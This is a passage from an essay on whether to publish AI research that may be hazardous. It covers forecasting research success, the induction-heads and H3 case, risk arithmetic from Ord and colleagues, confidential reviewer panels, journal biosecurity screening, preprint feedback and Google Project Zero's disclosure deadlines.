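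A language model did somewhat better. Wen and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search the literature. It got 29 of the 45 pairs right, seven more than the majority of experts but only two more than the best expert on each topic. On the full test of 1,585 pairs from several areas of AI, it scored 77%. Models without this training did no better than chance. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) found a similar pattern with a much smaller model. After training on past results, that model was right 77.1% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-5, without such training, was right 61.1% of the time.

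Results from other sciences are mixed. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) found that models beat experts, and that both were more accurate when they were more confident. But Wen and colleagues considered that test much easier, because the task was to tell a real abstract from a copy with altered findings. *SciPredict* (2026) asked AI models and human specialists to predict the outcomes of experiments in the natural sciences, with each question matched to a specialist in one of 33 narrow areas. The specialists were right about 20% of the time and the best AI models between 14% and 26%. The models' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right.

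None of these tests requires foreseeing what other people will do with an idea. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. Its benchmark gives a model a research community's papers up to some date, asks for up to five ideas the community will pursue next, and compares them with the papers that followed. Some of the models with better scores made broader forecasts, which are easier to fulfil, and Li and colleagues warned against treating a match as precise anticipation. A forecast as broad as "someone will use this to make models more efficient" would nearly always be correct, but it would rarely help a worried researcher.

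Judging a paper's quality or forecasting whether its method will succeed is therefore a poor substitute for judging its risk. A badly written paper can contain a dangerous method, and a method that works perfectly may be no use to anyone with bad intentions or a large budget. But a reviewer who can't tell whether an idea works will struggle to say how much harm it could do. The questions in these studies had definite answers and were mostly easier than the one porby's researcher needs answered, so the same people probably wouldn't do much better on that one.

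### Induction heads and H3

The uses of a finding are hardest to foresee when the people who use it work in a different field from the people who made it. In 2022, Anthropic published research on induction heads, which help a language model continue patterns. Its researchers argued that this ability explains most of how such models learn from examples in their prompts. That December, Fu, Dao and colleagues used the findings to design a new kind of model, which they described in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*.

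Most large language models were Transformers, which use attention. Attention compares each word with the others in the text, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. State space models instead carry a running summary from word to word. Their computation grows almost in proportion to the length, which makes them attractive for long texts, but they were worse than Transformers at language.

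To find out why, Fu and colleagues gave small models two exercises that Anthropic researchers had linked to learning from a prompt. In the induction exercise, the model reads a string of letters containing a special marker and has to recall which letter followed the marker. In the associative recall exercise, it reads letters paired with numbers and has to give the number for a particular letter. Existing state space models, such as S4D and Gated State Spaces, did badly.

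| Exercise | Guessing | S4D | Gated State Spaces | H3 | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 5% | 35.6% | 6.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Associative recall | 25% | 86.0% | 78.0% | 99.8% | 100% |

Fu and colleagues inferred that state space models lacked the ability to remember what came after a particular event and to compare words in different parts of a text. They built a new component, H3, to do both. One part of H3 keeps track of recent words, and another can store an item for the rest of the text. H3 then multiplies their outputs by other signals from the text, which lets it make comparisons.

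The new design, H3, nearly matched a Transformer on ordinary language. It scored 21.0 on a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better, compared with 20.6 for the Transformer and 24.9 for S4D. A hybrid that kept two layers of attention scored 19.6, beating the Transformer. Fu and colleagues built hybrids with up to 2.7 billion parameters and reported that they could generate text 2.4 times as fast as Transformers.

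Interpretability research helped diagnose what was wrong with a competing design, but this was only part of the advance. Some of the speed came from separate work on using computer chips more efficiently. Fu and colleagues also cited a different source for the associative recall exercise, so they might have found the weakness without Anthropic's research.

Safety researchers reacted only after H3, a design that drew on the induction-heads research, was public. One commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about H3, recalled that worried discussion on Twitter was one reason Hobbhahn and Chan wrote their post on whether to publish. The case study's author had thought the danger was mostly theoretical. The author didn't expect H3 or Hyena, a later design that drew on the same research, to bring powerful AI much closer, but now took the risk more seriously and was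 unsure whether publishing interpretability research was worth it.

The replies show that informed people can disagree widely even when they know the outcome. One commenter thought H3 should hardly change anyone's mind. AI researchers had credited interpretability for advances before, and as far as the commenter knew, none of those advances had reached the best models. Most attempts to build extra structure into neural networks stop helping as the networks grow. The commenter added that this also makes the record hard to learn from, because few advances last and a single lasting one could matter a great deal.

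Another commenter considered interpretability harmful overall, arguing that capabilities researchers will get more out of any general discovery about how models work because improving capabilities is easier than alignment and employs more people. This commenter counted many more attempts to use interpretability for capabilities than for alignment, and wanted researchers to study narrower topics, such as what models value, and publish only the parts that help alignment. Someone else objected that easier work can benefit less from a new idea, because one more way to improve capabilities may add little if there are already many, while alignment researchers who have no workable approach could gain enormously from their first.

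An alignment researcher reading about induction heads could have foreseen H3 only by knowing that state space models were promising, that they were failing at language, and that nobody had worked out why. A specialist in state space models might have seen the use for the exercises at once, but would probably have welcomed it instead of seeing a risk. A good panel would have needed both people, and it might still have recommended publication, perhaps rightly.

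Researchers kept working on state space models after H3. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) cites Mamba, a 2023 design by Albert Gu and Tri Dao, who was also one of the two lead researchers on H3. It also cites a 2024 paper whose title claims that Transformers are better at copying. Trouble with copying is close to the weakness that H3 was meant to fix. But AI companies often keep the designs of their best models private, so outsiders can't easily tell how much the induction-heads research contributed to AI progress by 2026.

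### Judging without feedback

People usually get better at forecasting by finding out when they were wrong. People who judge information hazards rarely find out, which is why Steven Byrnes warned that they can stay wrong for a very long time.

If a reviewer recommends secrecy and the researcher agrees, nobody learns what publication would have done. If the reviewer recommends publication, any harm may come years later through many other people's work, and observers may disagree about the connection, as they did over H3. Reviewers get the clearest feedback when someone else publishes the withheld idea, as reportedly happened to Conjecture with chain-of-thought prompting. Even then, they mostly learn whether the idea was rare, not whether withholding it was wise.

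Byrnes gave another reason why the signs of danger may come late. He imagined a world with modern aeroplanes but no rockets. The first rockets would be far worse than the best aeroplanes, and for years they would not fly at all because nobody had invented the fuel. If a future kind of AI differs from today's systems as rockets differ from aeroplanes, people could make important progress towards it without improving any benchmark. Byrnes thought the most hazardous AI research might be obscure theoretical neuroscience. Its models don't do anything impressive yet, so a reviewer who waits for impressive results before objecting would approve all of it.

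Direct feedback doesn't always change people's minds. After NeurIPS 2021, the organisers showed senior reviewers what a second committee had written about papers on which the two committees disagreed. Of those who responded, 48% said the paper could have been either accepted or rejected, 45% thought their own committee had been right, and only 7% thought the other committee had been.

### When the reviewer's reasoning is wrong

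A reviewer who says that a result is almost certainly safe is assuming that their own reasoning is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how much this assumption can matter when the stated risk is very low. The true chance of harm has two parts:

P(harm) = P(harm | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | argument unsound) × P(unsound).

A reviewer's estimate gives only P(harm | argument sound), the chance of harm given that the argument is sound. The overall chance of harm also depends on how often arguments like it are wrong, and how likely harm is when they are.

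Suppose that a reviewer puts the chance of disaster from a training method at one in a million, and that the chance would be 1% if the reviewer's reasoning were wrong.

| Chance that the reasoning is wrong | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 90,000 |
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 1,000 |

A failure rate of one in a thousand would be very good for an expert working on a familiar problem. For someone judging an unfamiliar field, one in ten seems more realistic. The overall risk is then about one in a thousand, which is a thousand times the reviewer's estimate of one in a million. The estimate has almost no effect on this result, which would still be about one in a thousand if the reviewer had said one in a billion.

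Ord and colleagues divided the ways an argument can fail into three. The underlying theory may be wrong, the model that applies it to the case may leave something out, or someone may make a mistake in the calculations. Such mistakes are common. They cited one study that found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, and another that estimated that 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers should be retracted.

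Ord and colleagues use Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test on 1 March 1954, as their example of a faulty model. The designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and one of its crew died. Ord and colleagues say the designers understood the relevant physics but had left reactions involving lithium-7 out of their model, and these supplied most of the energy. The designers were among the world's leading experts, working in their own field, and they knew the stakes were high.

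A second example comes from particle physics. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, physicists considered whether it might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. One influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion for each year of operation. Its argument had about 30 steps and relied partly on stars having survived similar collisions in nature. Ord and colleagues calculated that if each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

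The safety argument had a gap that nobody noticed until the collider had been running for five years. People could only be here to study the question if Earth had survived, so its survival was weaker evidence of safety than the physicists had assumed. When Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected for this in 2005, they estimated a lower risk than before, less than one in a trillion a year, so the physicists' conclusion held despite the flaw in their argument.

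Courts also have difficulty judging work outside their own field when they hear challenges to risky experiments. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a later collider would cause a black-hole disaster. No human argument is reliable enough to justify a probability that small.

The formula's weak point is the chance of harm when the argument is wrong. Nobody knows how to estimate it, and an anxious reviewer could pick a figure high enough to forbid anything. Ord and colleagues considered the objection that their reasoning might forbid dropping a pencil. They replied that because there is no plausible way for a pencil to end the world, not dropping it seems just as likely to cause disaster as dropping it, so the two possibilities cancel out. Similarly, if a reviewer has misunderstood a safety result, withholding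 it might also be the dangerous choice, because the finding might have made a later system safe.

The formula also changes little when a reviewer is already worried. If the reviewer puts the chance of harm at 10% and the other figures stay the same, a one in ten chance of faulty reasoning only lowers the estimate to about 9%. This gives porby's researcher reason to be much more suspicious of a confident "this is fine", especially from someone who has never trained a model, than of a moderate warning.

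### Better judgement and its cost in secrecy

Reviewers who know the field should understand a method better, but they won't necessarily foresee its results. The experts in Wen and colleagues' study and in *SciPredict* were judging their own areas and still often predicted wrongly. Choosing specialists also carries a risk, because the person best able to assess a result is often the person best able to exploit it. Even looking for the right specialist can reveal what kind of result the researcher has.

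Dividing the questions among several people, as in the plan for porby's trick, reduces this problem. Reviewers can also separately score the chance that the method works, the chance that others will build something harmful with it, and how bad that would be. Cortes and Lawrence recommended that conferences similarly score qualities such as rigour and originality separately, because reviewers may disagree only about how much weight each deserves. Separate scores would show a researcher whether two reviewers disagree about engineering or about values.

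Reviewers should also write down their estimates before they talk to one another. Otherwise they may all adopt the most senior person's opinion, and their errors would no longer be independent. Ord and colleagues thought independent replication was the most effective safeguard against faulty arguments. They also suggested having one team assess a risk objectively and another argue that it is serious, with each criticising the other in turn.

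The formula gives a rough idea of how much a second opinion reduces risk. Suppose two reviewers each have a one in ten chance of faulty reasoning and both conclude, for independent reasons, that a result is safe. The chance that both are wrong is one in a hundred, so the overall risk falls from about one in 1,000 to about one in 10,000. A 5% chance that the second reviewer leaks the result adds back about one in 20,000, so the researcher is still much better off asking for the second opinion.

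Consulting another reviewer is harder to justify when a result is probably dangerous. If the result has a one in two chance of being harmful, the same 5% chance of a leak adds a one in 40 risk of leaking something harmful, and a second opinion is unlikely to change the decision anyway. It makes more sense to seek extra opinions before releasing a result that looks safe than before withholding one that looks dangerous. Cortes and Lawrence also simulated larger panels and found that each extra reviewer improved consistency by less than the one before.

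A researcher can get some advice from software without much risk of a leak. Mule and colleagues' model has eight billion parameters, small enough to run privately on a good home computer, whereas using a commercial chatbot would mean sending the idea to a company that builds AI. But the small model can only predict which of two methods will score better on a benchmark, and porby's researcher has already measured that.

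Recorded forecasts could supply the missing feedback. A reviewer could write down, with a date, the probability that another group will publish the same result within two years, or that a capabilities paper will build on it. After a few dozen such forecasts, a researcher would have some idea whose judgement to trust. Ord and colleagues similarly suggested testing a method of estimating disasters by checking its predictions about smaller, more frequent ones.

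A record of reviewers' predictions about withheld results would itself be a hazard, like Kosoy's list of missing ingredients, because it would show a thief which ideas experts consider dangerous. It would also take years to score. Reviewers could avoid both problems by practising on public papers. They could take interpretability papers from a few years ago that they have not followed, predict which ones capabilities researchers went on to use, and check the citations the same afternoon. This exercise would reveal no secrets, and it would have included the paper on induction heads.

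## How much feedback reviewers and forum readers give

A reviewer's good judgement helps a researcher only if the reviewer agrees to read the work and then replies. porby looked for such reviewers in 2022, after proposing a central hub for research that was not obviously safe to make public. Researchers from any organisation, or from none, would submit work and see only what their permissions allowed. People with wider access would read the submissions and offer guidance to everyone else. porby expected them to be able to handle the volume, because the field was tiny and little of its work would need to go through the hub.

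porby then asked about a dozen people for their opinion. Their general reaction was that the hub might be useful if it took off, but it did not solve a problem that any of them had. Nobody was enthusiastic about doing the reading and advising. porby also came to expect that staff at large organisations would submit only work they would have published anyway. Someone could pay trusted, well-informed people to run the hub, but they would then have less time for research, which porby thought a questionable trade. porby still believed that the field had an important gap, but no longer thought this proposal filled it well.

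A dozen people is a small sample. If one researcher in five were willing to help, a group of twelve would still include no volunteers about 7% of the time. People who know enough to advise others also tend to have colleagues they can ask, so they may be poor judges of how much a hub is needed. Someone who had started alignment research a few days earlier commented on porby's post that they wanted feedback to steer them away from useless directions, but did not know whom to trust with potentially harmful ideas. In reply, porby suggested sending polite messages to researchers and said many would answer. But porby admitted that an adviser on dangerous ideas has to be both knowledgeable and trustworthy, and that few such people were available for frequent questions.

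Roman Leventov, another forum writer, thought porby had given up too easily. He proposed a single shared space, like the internal documents and chat of a safety laboratory, with no elaborate permissions and nobody assigned to connect people. Members would sign agreements on confidentiality, competition and publishing, but would not work for the laboratory or draw a salary. He could not imagine people leaving the space unused, since at least three of them had been frustrated enough to write posts about the problem. In his view, porby had asked whether the hub would solve individual researchers' problems, when the problem belonged to the whole field.

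The hub would depend on individual volunteers, and a shared space does not oblige them to answer questions, though Leventov is right that a field can need something that no single member would pay for. He also saw that few people might join. Academics want to publish, which would leave mainly independent researchers, and each new member would add some risk of a leak. porby had noticed that companies might also treat anyone who had read the hub's material as legally tainted, which would discourage the industry engineers who are best placed to say whether a training trick works.

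### Adviser lists, hotlines and Third Opinion

A list of advisers would be much simpler to set up. A commenter on Kosoy's 2020 post suggested a resource page that would include trusted people with a standing offer to give confidential feedback. The commenter thought this was feasible and uncontroversial, and that Kosoy's shared policy was worthwhile but much more ambitious. porby later suggested a register of people willing to answer occasional questions. Harris (2016) recalled in testimony to a committee of the US National Academies that biology journal editors had discussed the idea at an international meeting in 2008, and had wanted lists of relevant experts and a database of how earlier cases had turned out.

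The effective altruism community, which looks for the most effective ways to do good, also works on preventing pandemics. One member proposed a manual on information hazards, a restricted forum, and a hotline that newcomers could text to ask whether an idea was hazardous and where they might discuss it. The proposal responded to complaints about too much caution. Senior people disagreed about what was hazardous and could not easily explain their decisions, so junior people deferred to them and kept to a short list of approved ideas. Advocates of spending about $40 billion to stockpile respirators for 1% of the world's population would have to justify the expense by describing threats they preferred not to discuss. A grant-maker replied that much of the silence had other causes, such as lack of time and concern about relations with donors.

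Life scientists can use *Dual-Use Quickscan*, a web-based tool, to assess whether their research could be misused. Researchers can complete a checklist like this without describing their idea to anyone, but it only covers dangers that its designers thought of. A researcher who calls a hotline can get advice about a new kind of danger, but has to describe the idea to someone first.

For AI, the closest working service appears to be Third Opinion. OAISIS's *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments* announced it on 12 December 2024, and the non-profit, now called AIWI, still offers it. Someone who sees something worrying at work anonymously submits a question that contains no confidential information. Staff help refine the question, choose independent experts with the person asking, and relay messages between them. According to the founders' *Launching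 Third Opinion*, the service runs on GlobaLeaks, a free program for anonymous submissions that a commenter had suggested to porby two years earlier.

porby's researcher would fit Third Opinion poorly. The service is for people worried that their own organisation may be acting against the public interest, and this researcher has no organisation and is worried about their own discovery. AIWI's *Third Opinion* says that answers can take several weeks and that it cannot guarantee finding an expert. Its experts promise not to reveal the question, but may let it inform their own research and publications. AIWI considers any stricter promise unworkable, because a suitable expert will probably already be studying something related. That is reasonable for a question about company policy. For a training trick, it would allow the expert to do what the researcher is trying to prevent.

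The workload need not rule out a similar service for research. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reported that Psst, a related service for whistleblowers, had about 100 requests for support in its first year. If a research service had as many, and three reviewers spent two hours each on every request, it would need 600 hours of review a year. That is about an hour a week for each of a dozen volunteers, or roughly a third of a full-time job. Beren's prediction that trusted insiders would be overwhelmed seems right if they have to assess a whole field's output, but much less so if people bring them only the few results that worry them.

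### What a reviewer can settle in two hours

In two hours, a specialist can read a short description and answer some limited questions. They may recognise the idea from an existing paper, or remember that someone tried it and it failed. They can usually identify the details a reader would need to reproduce the result, which are the ones to leave out. They may also know someone better qualified to judge the idea. These answers are useful even when the reviewer has no opinion on the danger, since an existing paper may make most of the worry unnecessary.

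The same reviewer cannot work out in two hours whether publication would speed up AI progress more than it would help safety. That depends on how many developers would adopt the method, what they would have done without it, and how soon someone else would have found it. The reviewer also can't say what a rival company will build unless they work there, and an employee probably shouldn't disclose that. A reviewer pressed for an overall verdict will probably give one anyway, and the researcher may mistake a first impression for an assessment.

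AIWI advises people to ask about thresholds, such as what would make a practice worrying, and compare the answer with facts they keep private. porby's researcher could ask how large a saving in training costs would have to be before an expert advised against publishing the method. The question reveals less if the researcher also asks about other kinds of result. AIWI also suggests using a language model on one's own computer to reword a question and disguise the writer's style.

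A first message from porby's researcher might read:

> I work alone on how models behave on unfamiliar inputs. I have a result that may help safety but could also help people build more capable models, and I would like a private opinion before I decide who should see it. Could you spare up to two hours to read two pages? I'd need you to agree first not to repeat the idea or use it in your own work, so please tell me if your job would make that difficult. I'd like to know whether anyone has published this or tried it and failed, which details you would leave out of a public version, and who could judge it better than you. I'm not asking you to decide whether I should publish. A one-line "no" by the 20th would help. If I don't hear from you, I'll ask someone else and won't take your silence as approval.

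The message leaves out the dangerous parts of the announcement, which are the model's size and the fact that it beat a commercial one. The sender asks for the promise before sending the two pages, because a reviewer can't forget the idea after reading them. Stating how long the work will take should also help, since a busy person can more easily agree to two hours than to an open-ended role like the one porby was offering.

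### Screening a thousand results

Even a fairly accurate panel will raise many false alarms if dangerous results are rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 results are dangerous, and that reviewers catch 70% of those but wrongly flag 10% of the rest. They will catch 7 dangerous results, miss 3, and hold back 99 harmless ones, so only about one in fifteen flagged results is dangerous. A cleared result has about a 0.3% chance of being dangerous, down from 1% before review.

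Screening is worthwhile if stopping one dangerous result justifies holding back about 14 harmless ones. That depends on what happens to the 99 harmless results. Holding them back is easy to accept if they are published a month later, but much harder if nobody ever looks at them again, which is close to the complaint about biosecurity.

A second panel could re-examine everything the first one flagged and release whatever it thought harmless. Or researchers could send in only the results that worry them. The table's figures are based on the assumptions that every panel has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, and that the researchers send in 100 results, including 8 of the 10 dangerous ones.

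| Procedure | Reviews needed | Dangerous results held back | Harmless results held back | Dangerous results released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One panel sees everything | 1,000 | 7 | 99 | 3 |
| A second panel rechecks what the first flagged | 1,106 | 4.9 | 9.9 | 5.1 |
| Researchers send in only what worries them | 100 | 5.6 | 9.2 | 4.4 |

A second panel removes nine tenths of the false alarms but also releases two of the dangerous results the first panel caught. Reviewing only the results that researchers themselves worry about does slightly better on both counts, with less than a tenth of the work. This advantage depends on how well researchers recognise danger in their own results. If they sent in only 5 of the dangerous ones, the panel would stop 3.5 on average, and the other 5 would be released unchecked.

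### What journals do with flagged papers

Biology journals have screened papers for dangerous content for much longer than anyone in AI safety. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) has one of the most developed procedures. Its editors described it in a 2015 editorial, *Dual-Use Research of Concern (DURC) Review at American Society for Microbiology Journals* (Casadevall, Dermody and colleagues). *Biorisk Management Case Study* (Gordon, Casini and colleagues, 2023) sets out the steps as they stood eight years later. Software searches every manuscript for worrying words and for the names of organisms and toxins on a US government list. People also go through a set of questions about how someone could misuse the work. If either check raises a concern, the editor-in-chief reviews the paper, sometimes with a committee that includes current and former members of the government's advisory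 board on biosecurity.

According to Gordon and colleagues, ASM's 16 journals had never rejected a manuscript or removed material from one over dual-use concerns, though they had published some manuscripts with an accompanying editorial. Casadevall and colleagues cited a survey of 127 chief editors, none of whom had refused a paper on biosecurity grounds alone. In a reply, Nightingale (2015) recalled one editor whose journal had rejected two papers after failing to resolve its concerns. One of those papers then appeared elsewhere.

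Harris knew of no other rejections in more than a decade, but she knew of two papers whose authors had agreed to remove genetic sequences before publication. In the same period, the US government had asked its advisory board to review only six manuscripts. She concluded that results dangerous enough to restrict are very rare, and expected them to stay fairly rare as science advanced.

That may be right, but rejections could also be rare because editors seldom recognise danger or feel unable to act on it. Harris reported that only 11 of the 127 editors had any experience of biosecurity review. About three quarters thought they had a duty to consider biosecurity threats, yet nine in ten of the journals without a written policy had no plans to adopt one. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* also found that only a minority of life science journals had written policies.

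American editors also had few options between publishing a paper and rejecting it. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation for Dual-Use and Gain-of-Function* explains that since 1985, US policy has been to either publish fundamental research openly or classify it. Classifying a paper is impractical after scientists have done the work in an ordinary laboratory, so editors have nearly always published in full, often after asking for more detail about safety precautions. By that stage, the researchers have usually described the work to colleagues and funders. Editors told the 2008 meeting that they did not want to be the only gatekeepers and would prefer that someone check research from the beginning. In 2023, ASM repeated the request for earlier review and offered its own screening as a model for other publishers.

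The number of rejections would therefore be a poor measure of success for a private panel that reviews AI research. The panel might do most of its good by persuading researchers to drop a few details, as in the two papers Harris mentioned. It would be more informative to report how many results the panel flagged and what it changed, if it could do so without revealing the results. A private panel has an advantage over a journal because it can see the work before anyone has written a paper.

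### How many readers reply

A researcher who publishes instead of asking a panel may expect readers to point out what is wrong. The best figures on how often they do so come from biology and medicine. In *Characterization of Comments About bioRxiv and medRxiv Preprints*, Carneiro, da Costa and colleagues (2023) looked at 52,736 preprints posted in 2020. After seven and a half months on average, 7.3% had received at least one comment on bioRxiv or medRxiv. Half the comments they examined were no longer than 43 words.

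Carneiro and colleagues analysed 1,125 comments in which someone other than the preprint's authors discussed its content. Of these, 62% made a criticism, correction or suggestion, but only 9% openly questioned a conclusion, and fewer than 2% provided new data or a new analysis. Together, the study's figures imply that roughly one preprint in 17 received any outside comment on its content, and fewer than one in a hundred had a conclusion openly questioned. The criticisms were mostly about study design, data collection, analysis and interpretation. The risk of misuse is not among the main subjects the study reports.

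Comments also take time to arrive. *Analysis of single comments left for bioRxiv preprints till September 2019* covers 1,983 papers that each had exactly one comment. Half of the comments by outsiders came more than 23 days after the paper appeared. In that time, a capable developer could have tried porby's trick many times. Full reviews made up 12% of the outsiders' comments and arrived after a median of 46 days. Praise was more than twice as common as criticism.

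These figures leave out email, social media and conversation, where much scientific criticism happens. They may also not reflect how much feedback people get on forums such as LessWrong, whose members go there to argue. Kosoy's and porby's posts both drew thoughtful replies, and Leahy got expert help after his announcement about GPT-2. But Kosoy and porby were writing about policy, which any interested reader can discuss, and Leahy's model was a copy of one that was already famous. An unknown researcher with a technical result needs readers who are willing to work through it.

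Public readers are also unlikely to assume that checking a paper for danger is their job, even when nobody else has done it. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* cites an analysis in which 68% of preprint servers did some screening or moderation before papers appeared. It also examines the policies of three major servers, including the one AI researchers use most, and finds possible gaps. A reader could easily assume that the server had considered the risk when it had left that to readers.

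Comments were much longer when they came from organised efforts such as journal clubs and university classes. Carneiro and colleagues had only 75 of these in their sample, more than two thirds of them from a single immunology project. Their median length was 426 words, ten times the median for all the comments, and all but one contained a criticism, correction or suggestion. A researcher who wants careful comments on a public paper should therefore arrange for particular people to write them, and could just as well ask those people before publication.

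More publicity would bring more comments, but also more people who could use the result. Suppose that one reader in a thousand will write something useful about the risk, and that one in a hundred works on capabilities and could apply the method. To get three useful comments, the researcher needs about 3,000 readers, of whom 30 could apply the method. Comments can also add to the danger, because someone who explains convincingly how others could misuse a result also tells them how to do it, in a place where everyone interested in the result will look. If the first commenter points out that the method would also work for training much larger models, deleting the post afterwards will not help much.

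### AI systems as first readers

An AI system could read a result immediately, without taking up a colleague's afternoon. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025), a survey, describes language models as a promising first filter for journals, able to check whether a manuscript suits the journal, look for plagiarism and give a first impression of its quality. It cites accuracy of up to 90% when models choose relevant papers from their abstracts. Similar accuracy in screening for danger would say little about whether a filter catches dangerous results, because if ten results in a thousand were dangerous, a filter that approved everything would be 99% accurate.

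*Malicious Repurposing of Open Science Artefacts by Using Large Language Models* (2026) used simulated proposals for misusing the products of 51 papers on language technology. The researchers concluded that language models could not yet judge such proposals fairly or reliably, even after steps to reduce bias, and that human judgement remained essential. They did not carry out any of the proposals, so nobody knows which would have worked.

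Models look more useful for checking whether an idea is new. The organisers of the AI conference AAAI-26 wanted to catch authors who had submitted nearly the same paper twice. *AAAI-26 Dual Submissions* (2026) reports that some papers with very similar abstracts made independent contributions, so the organisers had to compare the full texts. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 to score the overlap between pairs of anonymous manuscripts. Among papers submitted to AAAI itself, people then examined the pairs with the two highest scores. The organisers used GPT-5 only to decide what to read first, and made every decision about violations themselves.

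porby's researcher could do something similar without telling anyone about the trick. They could download a few thousand papers on training methods, have a model on their own computer pick out the ones most like the trick, and read those themselves. Searching online for the trick's exact details would be faster but would send a description of it to the search company. If an earlier paper turns up, the researcher can see from later work whether anyone managed to use the idea. If nothing turns up, the first question in the message to a human reviewer still needs an answer, because failed attempts rarely get published.

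## Whether publicity brings a remedy before misuse: evidence from computer security

People who find flaws in software have argued for decades about whom to tell. If they tell only the vendor (the company or project that makes the software), they give attackers no help, but the vendor is free to do nothing. Publishing the flaw at once warns users and embarrasses the vendor, but also shows attackers the flaw before anyone has repaired it.

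For more than a decade, Google's security researchers let vendors choose when a flaw was made public. According to Google Project Zero (2019), the company's team for finding serious flaws, many fixes took over six months and some never came. Other people who found flaws posted full details on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, sometimes with working attack code, when users had no patch (a fix they could install).

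Coordinated disclosure with a deadline became the usual compromise. In 2000, the consultant Jeff Forristal, then known only as Rain Forest Puppy, drafted an early version called RFPolicy. Under it, according to Dark Reading's *Coordinated Disclosure, Bug Bounties Help Speed Patches*, the finder of a flaw would normally wait for a fix, but could publish alone if the vendor stopped sending regular updates or took unreasonably long. Google's Project Zero started in 2014 with a strict 90-day limit. iTnews' *Google's Project Zero firms up 90-day disclosure policy* reports that vendors and other researchers soon criticised the limit, and that the team relaxed it slightly in 2015.

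### One flaw from report to publication

Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a vendor has 90 days to release a patch. If it does, Project Zero gives users another 30 days to install the patch before publishing the technical details. If it doesn't, Project Zero publishes them on day 90. A 2026 Windows flaw listed on Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page illustrates this.

| Date in 2026 | Day | Step |
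|---|---|---|
| 23 July | 0 | Project Zero sends Microsoft a private technical report |
| about 30 July | 7 | Project Zero announces that it has reported a flaw in Windows, without details |
| 11 August | 19 | Microsoft releases a fix, and the first known user's device installs it |
| 10 September | 49 | The 30 days for installing the fix run out, and the details can come out |
| 21 October | 90 | Project Zero would have published on this date if Microsoft had released nothing |

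A vendor that needs slightly longer can ask Project Zero for up to 14 more days, and the details then come out on day 120. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor has only seven days. If a vendor says it won't fix a flaw, Project Zero publishes the report along with its own assessment of the vendor's answer. By default, the team also doesn't share reports early with other organisations that a flaw affects. It has seen such arrangements lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. A private panel of AI researchers would have much the same problems.

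Project Zero introduced the early announcement as a trial in July 2025. Willis (2025), a member of the team, explained that a chip maker may finish a fix months before the phone companies that use its chips pass it on to customers. Willis hoped that those companies would ask for the fix sooner if they knew a report existed. Willis also expected more public attention to unfixed flaws but no material help for attackers, because everyone already assumes that complicated software has flaws. In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier expressed mixed feelings about the change.

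The safety of the announcement depends on that assumption. An attacker learns almost nothing from "We have found a flaw in Windows." porby's researcher can't make a similar announcement, because announcing the trick would itself be an idea hazard.

By 3 November 2026, Project Zero's tracker listed 57 resolved reports from that year, with a median time to a fix of 42 days. Three fixes had taken more than 90 days. Another six reports were past their deadline with no fix, and five of those concerned Google's own Android software or Pixel phones. Project Zero knew when the fix first reached a user's device in only 11 of the 57 resolved cases. Lin and colleagues found delays of 35 days to more than a year in the spread of fixes between related products.

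### Whether the threat of publication speeds up patches

Project Zero is very satisfied with its disclosure deadlines. Between February 2015 and July 2025, it closed 1,927 reports. Vendors fixed 84.5% of these within 90 days and another 12.4% in the grace period. Project Zero published the remaining 60 flaws without a patch. One vendor's responses became 40% faster over seven years, and another began releasing security updates twice as often.

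This evidence is encouraging, but it has no comparison group. Vendors may have become faster for other reasons, and they have good reason to take a report from Google seriously. Google Project Zero also understands that some vendors have prioritized its reports at the expense of those without a deadline. Some of the apparent gain may therefore come from vendors changing the order in which they handle reports.

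Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, compared flaws across many vendors. They estimated that disclosure made a vendor 137% more likely to patch and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors responded faster to flaws that had gone through CERT/CC, an American centre that passes reports from finders to vendors. Arora and colleagues thought the centre's close contacts with vendors and its analysis of flaws might explain this, so part of the remedy may come from a competent go-between.

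A later analysis of the group's data makes the result less certain. The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) plotted how long flaws from 2001 to 2003 stayed unpatched, and found that publicly disclosed flaws lasted longer than those disclosed only to the vendor. This may be because finders kept the most dangerous flaws private and vendors fixed those first. After accounting for severity in a statistical model, the post concluded that privately reported flaws took 35% longer to patch, or 63% longer in a revised version.

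That conclusion looks like a misreading. The model estimates how each factor changes the rate at which patches appear, so a positive coefficient normally means faster patching. The coefficients for severity and open-source software were positive, which fits this reading, since Arora and colleagues had found that vendors patch severe flaws and open-source flaws faster. The overall coefficient for private reporting was also positive, which suggests that private reports got quicker patches, as they did in the raw data. But the reanalysis fitted the data poorly and averaged several effects by hand, so it isn't strong evidence either way.

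None of these studies randomly assigned flaws to public or private disclosure. The best argument for a deadline may still be Project Zero's experience of working without one, since vendors with no deadline sometimes never fix the flaw.

### What attackers do after publication

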